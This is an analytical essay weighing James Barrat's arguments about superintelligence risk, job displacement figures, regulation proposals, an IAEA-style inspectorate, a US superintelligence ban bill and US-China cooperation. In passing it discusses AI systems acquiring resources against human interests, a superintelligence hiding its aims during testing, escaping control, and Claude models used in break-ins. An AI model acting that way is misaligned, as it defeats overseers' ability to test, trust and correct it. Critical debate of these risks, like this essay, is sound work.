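Joe, from Penfield, asked whether an AI that used up the Earth's resources would destroy itself. Barrat answered that something with a thousand times our foresight wouldn't chop down the tree it was standing on. His reply is sound, because a machine doesn't require clean air or farmland and so can take what we need without destroying itself.

A YouTube commenter wrote that AI isn't sentient, that people are building the data centres, and that the heads of AI companies are "snake oil salesmen." Barrat was right that sentience doesn't matter, since Omohundro's chess robot causes trouble without feeling anything.

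The commenter was right to challenge Barrat about data centres. Earlier in the hour, Barrat had called AI "a hungry beast" and cited the size of the data centres as a sign that we were already competing with it for resources. But companies decided to build them because they expect to make money. Barrat replied that data centres will soon build themselves, but that prediction doesn't make today's construction boom evidence that AI has a drive to acquire resources.

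Barrat never answered the charge that company heads exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, although Dawson repeated it. Their public warnings aren't enough to refute it. Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) notes that Anthropic's chief executive signed a 2023 statement on the "risk of extinction from AI," but a suspicious listener would call that part of the sales pitch. Barrat could have made the stronger point that Yudkowsky and Omohundro were warning about AI years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, when there was no product to sell.

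Near the end, a listener named David accused Barrat of shilling for book sales, and said that nanobots and computronium were just science fiction and that China and Russia would carry on regardless. Barrat held up the new book and said that anyone who wanted to be rich wouldn't write nonfiction. That reply addresses his motives, which don't affect whether he is right. He didn't defend the nanobots, and he could have dropped them, because his argument depends only on a superintelligence having some way to win.

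### Optimists, sceptics and reviewers

Nobody on the programme argued that AI would turn out well. Dawson called Barrat "absolutely prescient" and cited industry leaders to support him. He played a clip of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that nobody had yet discovered how to align a very powerful system. Dawson didn't mention that the clip was from 2023. He also said that Altman put the risk of extinction at 2% and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put it at about 25%. "Nobody would get on an airplane with those numbers," he said.

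Dawson gave no source for either number, and Amodei's is usually quoted as the chance of things going very badly, which includes more than extinction. Barrat agreed about the aeroplane, then said that people drive cars all the time at what he thought were worse odds of a crash.

The festivals in November 2025 didn't pair him with an optimist either. In Austin his fellow panellist was Tim Wu, a specialist in competition policy. In Miami it was Adam Becker, whose book, according to the Miami Book Fair, investigates the "implausible and often immoral" futures that Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Altman imagine. Becker and Barrat both distrust these men. But if those futures are implausible, superintelligence may be too, which would undermine Barrat's main worry.

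The optimist Barrat talks about most is Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward in *The Singularity Is Nearer* to human and artificial intelligence merging. Barrat disagrees with him about what will happen to humans, but they agree on a lot about the machines. In May 2026 Barrat borrowed Kurzweil's observation that human brains are "flatlining" while AI grows exponentially. He also shares Kurzweil's view that machines will become conscious as they get more intelligent.

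Barrat accepts that current AI has benefits in medicine, robotics and science, as Kirkus Reviews notes in a favourable review, and he thinks superintelligence might bring cures. But he thinks the same abilities make AI dangerous, so pointing to more benefits wouldn't change his mind.

Reviewers have complained more about how he treats people who disagree. Publishers Weekly found few alternative perspectives in the 2025 book and concluded that it "frightens more than it convinces." The audiobook is advertised as an analysis of where both "doomsayers and techno-optimists fall short," but Barrat writes that he doesn't think we're going to make it. Peter (2014) made a similar complaint earlier, in a review of *Our Final Invention* on the Bayesian Investor Blog, writing that Barrat wasn't curious enough about why many AI experts disagreed and dismissed them as unable or unwilling to think clearly.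 When Dawson asked in May 2026 why more people weren't alarmed, Barrat said that they were "not smart enough in this very narrow study."

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and teaches at Stanford, would not fit that explanation well. In Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, an October 2026 interview that was not a reply to Barrat, he called it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He would rather the public worried about near-term risks such as cybersecurity. But Barrat and Omohundro describe a different danger, in which a very capable system with a badly chosen goal treats people as an obstacle. To answer them, Kaplan would have to explain why that wouldn't happen.

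## What did he say about jobs and regulation?

Barrat links jobs to regulation through political power. In the book excerpt on Big Think, he quotes Peter Park, an AI safety researcher, who says that big tech companies want to "reduce the economic leverage of humans to zero" and have no plan for protecting people's rights afterwards. Barrat argues that when people lose their jobs, they lose their money and with it their influence over lobbies and politicians.

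If this is right, regulation can come too late even if no machine ever resists shutdown. People have to win protections while companies still need their labour, because afterwards they will have little to bargain with.

The argument leaves out voting. Pensioners do no paid work, but politicians still court them because they vote. Park's fear makes more sense in the long run. Governments that rely on oil revenue have often felt free to ignore their citizens, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might do the same.

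### Jobs exposed and jobs lost

Barrat's first piece of evidence is that 260,000 technology jobs disappeared in 2023. The number is about right, since Fortune (2024) cites a count of 263,000 by Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks job cuts. But Barrat attributes the cuts to "the AI revolution," and the timing doesn't fit. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and Amazon, Salesforce and Spotify were already cutting thousands of jobs in January. Fortune blames over-hiring during the pandemic. Allwork.Space (2023) adds that companies expanded while interest rates were low and then faced higher ones. It also reports 165,000 layoffs in 2022, when ChatGPT existed for only the last month.

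He also cites a poll in which 41 percent of executives expected to employ fewer people within five years because of AI. That matches *Leading through the great disruption 2024* (2024), a survey of 2,000 executives in nine countries by Adecco Group, a large staffing company. The executives gave their expectations in early 2024, so the five years run until 2029.

The largest number he cites comes from Goldman Sachs, which he says warned that generative AI could "remove or drastically affect" up to 300 million jobs. The bank's economists Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues wrote in March 2023 that AI could expose "the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs" to automation. "Equivalent" here means that if AI could do a quarter of the work in each of four jobs, that would count as one full-time job exposed, though all four people might stay employed.

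Hatzius and colleagues based their estimate on a database of tasks in more than 900 US occupations, judging which tasks AI could do. They assumed, for illustration, that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the tasks and help workers in jobs where it could do between 10% and 49%. On that basis, AI would replace 7% of US workers, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected. Goldman Sachs said in its summary that not all the automated work would lead to layoffs.

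Those estimates could now be too low. Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI could manage tasks only up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and AI has improved a great deal since 2023. But neither source supports Barrat's claim that, according to the Adecco poll, the Goldman forecast could come true in five years. Adecco asked executives about their own companies, and the Goldman economists were writing about the coming decades.

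The McKinsey figures are further from the original. Barrat says that by 2030 AI could displace 400 to 800 million workers worldwide and create 130 to 230 million jobs, which would leave at least 170 million fewer jobs. McKinsey did publish the displacement range, in a 2017 report on automation of every kind, five years before ChatGPT. The 400 million comes from the report's middle scenario and the 800 million from its fastest. In its slowest scenario, automation takes over almost none of the hours people work.

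The second range doesn't fit the report at all. McKinsey expected rising incomes to create 250 to 280 million jobs through spending on consumer goods, not counting new work in healthcare, construction or technology. In nearly all its scenarios, the six large countries it studied would be at or close to full employment in 2030. But it warned that the transition would be very hard. Up to a third of workers in the United States and Germany might need new skills and a new occupation, and wages would suffer if displaced workers took years to find jobs.

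Barrat says a Brookings Institution study, for which he gives no title or year, predicted that AI would displace 1.3 to 2.3 million US jobs by 2030 and create 1.4 to 2.4 million. Those figures don't support his argument, because both ends of the range have 100,000 more jobs created than lost. A newer Brookings study, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), supports it better. It counted 37.1 million US workers in highly exposed jobs. Most of them, 26.5 million, are in occupations where workers could generally cope with changing jobs, but 6.1 million are badly placed to adapt and would be the first to lose the leverage Park talks about.

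### What has happened to employment?

Barrat wrote in 2025 that chatbots had "already replaced everyone from graphic designers to customer service representatives." Call centres are a good test of this claim because chatbots are best at answering routine questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) found that the world's call centres employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row. Before that, it had not fallen year on year in any quarter since 2009.

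Several things could explain a decline like that, but Revelio Labs compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Before ChatGPT, employment in the two rose in step. Afterwards, other office work kept growing while call-centre employment stalled or shrank. Of the call-centre workers who changed jobs, only 10.8% moved into better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half went into other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

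But Fortune (2026) reported in May that offshore call-centre employment was still growing. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to the magazine that AI makes it easier to hire across borders by lowering the language barrier. The Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). That figure includes back-office work as well as phone calls. So AI has probably started to reduce call-centre work, but more slowly than "already replaced" implies.

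The wider figures don't show mass unemployment either. Employers blamed AI for nearly a quarter of the job cuts they announced in the United States in 2026, according to Revill's *AI will not trigger employment collapse, staffing company Adecco Group says* (July 2026). But employment rates across the OECD's 38 member countries, most of them rich, were at record highs. Denis Machuel, the Adecco chief executive whom Barrat quotes on AI as a "great disruptor," told Revill that "a job apocalypse is not on the horizon" and that some companies were using AI as cover for cuts they would have made anyway. Adecco makes its money by placing workers, so Machuel has reason to be optimistic, but he accepted that some entry-level jobs were disappearing.

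Barrat fits the label "alarmed", which a Carnegie Endowment paper uses for people who expect AI to take over a large portion of white-collar work within about a decade. He told WXXI in May 2026 that he had stopped "hounding" his children to learn programming and now hounds them to learn to work with AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves. He added that the agents would soon be creating agents. If so, his new advice would be short-lived too. Google DeepMind's October 2026 figures on its own code suggest that software companies still need people for now.

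### From oversight to unplugging

In September 2025 Barrat ended his Next Big Idea Club piece by asking for "strong oversight, regulations, and a commitment to transparency." He didn't say who should provide the oversight or what the regulations should forbid. Tarter lists the same three things in his podcast summary. Regulation came up again in Barrat's March 2026 episode with Byford, and the episode notes also mention "profit over responsibility."

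By May 2026 Barrat had a set of proposals. Dawson asked him on WXXI whether the first step was to unplug AI right now, and Barrat said he had "no reservation" about doing so. He said that if he were king, he would stop AI until people understood how it works, take it away from children, and keep it off the internet and away from sensitive infrastructure. He also wanted massive funding for research, "a Los Alamos project" for safe AI, and an international inspection body.

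Understanding is a strange condition to set. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing quite how they work, because they could test whether patients woke up. Dawson offered a better condition, a treaty that allows AI only if its makers can demonstrate alignment, but there is no agreed test for alignment. The Los Alamos comparison has the same problem. The physicists there knew what a working bomb would do and could set one off in the desert to check, whereas a superintelligence that behaves well in testing might be aligned or might be hiding its aims until it can act on them.

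Barrat himself said that Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on the problem for 20 years and hadn't "gotten anywhere." But the institute is small, so its record is weak evidence of what thousands of well-funded scientists could do. Those scientists would need working models to study, so Barrat's shutdown would have to exempt the laboratories.

### What the atomic agency can do

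Barrat's model for the inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He said a country needs the agency's approval before starting up a plutonium refinery or building a power plant, and that the agency's inspectors can look inside plants and down silos.

National regulators, not the IAEA, license nuclear power plants. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this. The IAEA publishes safety standards and sends experts to review plants, usually at a government's invitation. Its main power is to check that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material, send the agency the designs of new facilities and let its inspectors in. If a country cheats, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't force anyone to comply.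 North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The inspectors don't check missile silos either. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and those five choose which civilian sites to open to inspection. An AI agency on the same terms would have the least access in the United States and China, the two countries that lead the field.

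An AI model is also harder to track than plutonium, because it is a file that anyone with access can copy. Inspectors would do better to count the specialised chips used to train the largest models, because those chips sit in enormous data centres and come from very few factories.

Like Barrat, the leaders of OpenAI, whom he distrusts, have called for this. In 2023 they proposed "something like an IAEA", according to the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, which published a reply arguing that the IAEA model had already failed. The agency's record is better than that, because most countries that could build a nuclear bomb haven't. But it works by slowing proliferation and raising the alarm, and Barrat thinks a single failure with superintelligence would be final.

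Part of the difference between his 2025 and 2026 proposals comes from the format. The 2025 text had one sentence on remedies and no interviewer to ask for more, and Barrat said in May that he had been "touting the IAEA for a long time." His call to unplug AI, however, looks like a real change. In 2025 he wanted rules so that we could "move forward" and stay in control, but eight months later he wanted to stop first and said it was "practically too late now."

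### Why has nobody stopped it?

Barrat said in May 2026 that "the rich guys have bought the regulators," and he repeated the line. He said that members of Congress were in the pockets of the big AI companies, that President Trump was "completely allergic" to regulation, and that AI companies didn't have to pass any standards. He offered no figures on lobbying or donations. His claim about standards was too strong, because the European Union had placed safety duties on the makers of the most powerful models in August 2025.

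His other explanation is that nothing has frightened people enough. He quoted Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, who said of automation that we need "a chastening accident," one that hurts enough to change our behaviour but leaves us able to change it. Barrat linked this to the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which argues that complex systems inevitably have accidents. One of Perrow's cases, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, was chastening in Wallach's sense because it released little radiation but led US regulators to tighten their rules.

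Barrat wished for such an accident with AI but didn't expect one, because he thinks AI's accidents will be "terminal." That is true only of a superintelligence that has already escaped. Weaker systems can fail in ways people survive, as Claude models did in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026.

By that September, people in both industry and government had begun calling for a pause, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Maura Barrett (2026) reported for Scripps News, in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, that technology executives had urged the United Nations to act. If the companies controlled the regulators, their chiefs wouldn't need to call for rules in public, though they could still lobby in private against the ones that cost them most.

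The bill in those headlines is close to what Barrat wants. It would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has safety rules and a review process in place (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Offenders could get 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty." Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.

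The bill's sponsors define superintelligence to include systems that only "match" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI. Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would apply to existing systems, which would presumably please Barrat.

It hasn't become law. Cappelletti said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses. That makes strong AI legislation much more likely, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), but Trump would still have to sign it.

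Trump has turned out to be less opposed to regulation than Barrat said. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary framework for companies to show their top models to the government before release, and the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Lawfare called the result a "de facto" licensing system in an October article. The system gives officials some of the power Barrat wanted, but without published standards like those that car and aircraft makers have to meet.

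### Would China stop too?

David, the listener who accused Barrat of shilling for book sales, also raised the most practical objection. If America stopped developing AI, he wrote, China and Russia would continue, and if every country signed a treaty, their intelligence services would continue in secret. He thought it better to build an AI that could fight on our side against the others.

Barrat replied that he hoped China also wanted to survive. He agreed with the physicist Max Tegmark that America should work with China instead of competing, and he predicted that both countries would get scared and cooperate, as they would against an approaching asteroid. Nate Soares, who helped put Omohundro's drives into mathematical form, made a similar case for joint action in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025).

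But unlike an approaching asteroid, increasingly powerful AI brings a country money and military strength until it goes wrong. Fear produces cooperation only if both governments believe that the winner of the race would die too. A government that expects to control its own superintelligence has a strong reason to keep racing. Barrat could have pointed out that David's plan depends on that expectation, since an AI "in our corner" is useful only if it obeys us. He also didn't answer the point about secret programmes, although his inspectorate would be the obvious place to start.

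He added that China's AI wasn't "that great" and that for a long time Chinese companies had just put "shells" over American models such as Claude. Chinese companies do train their own models. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six of them of training on the outputs of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, but that is different from putting a shell over one. If China is behind, a freeze would leave it in second place, which makes it harder to persuade Beijing to accept the deal. Sanders and Casar would combine international agreements with export controls, so that countries that refused would at least have trouble getting the technology.

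China shows signs of the fear Barrat was counting on. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. China is also guarding its position. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, though the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.
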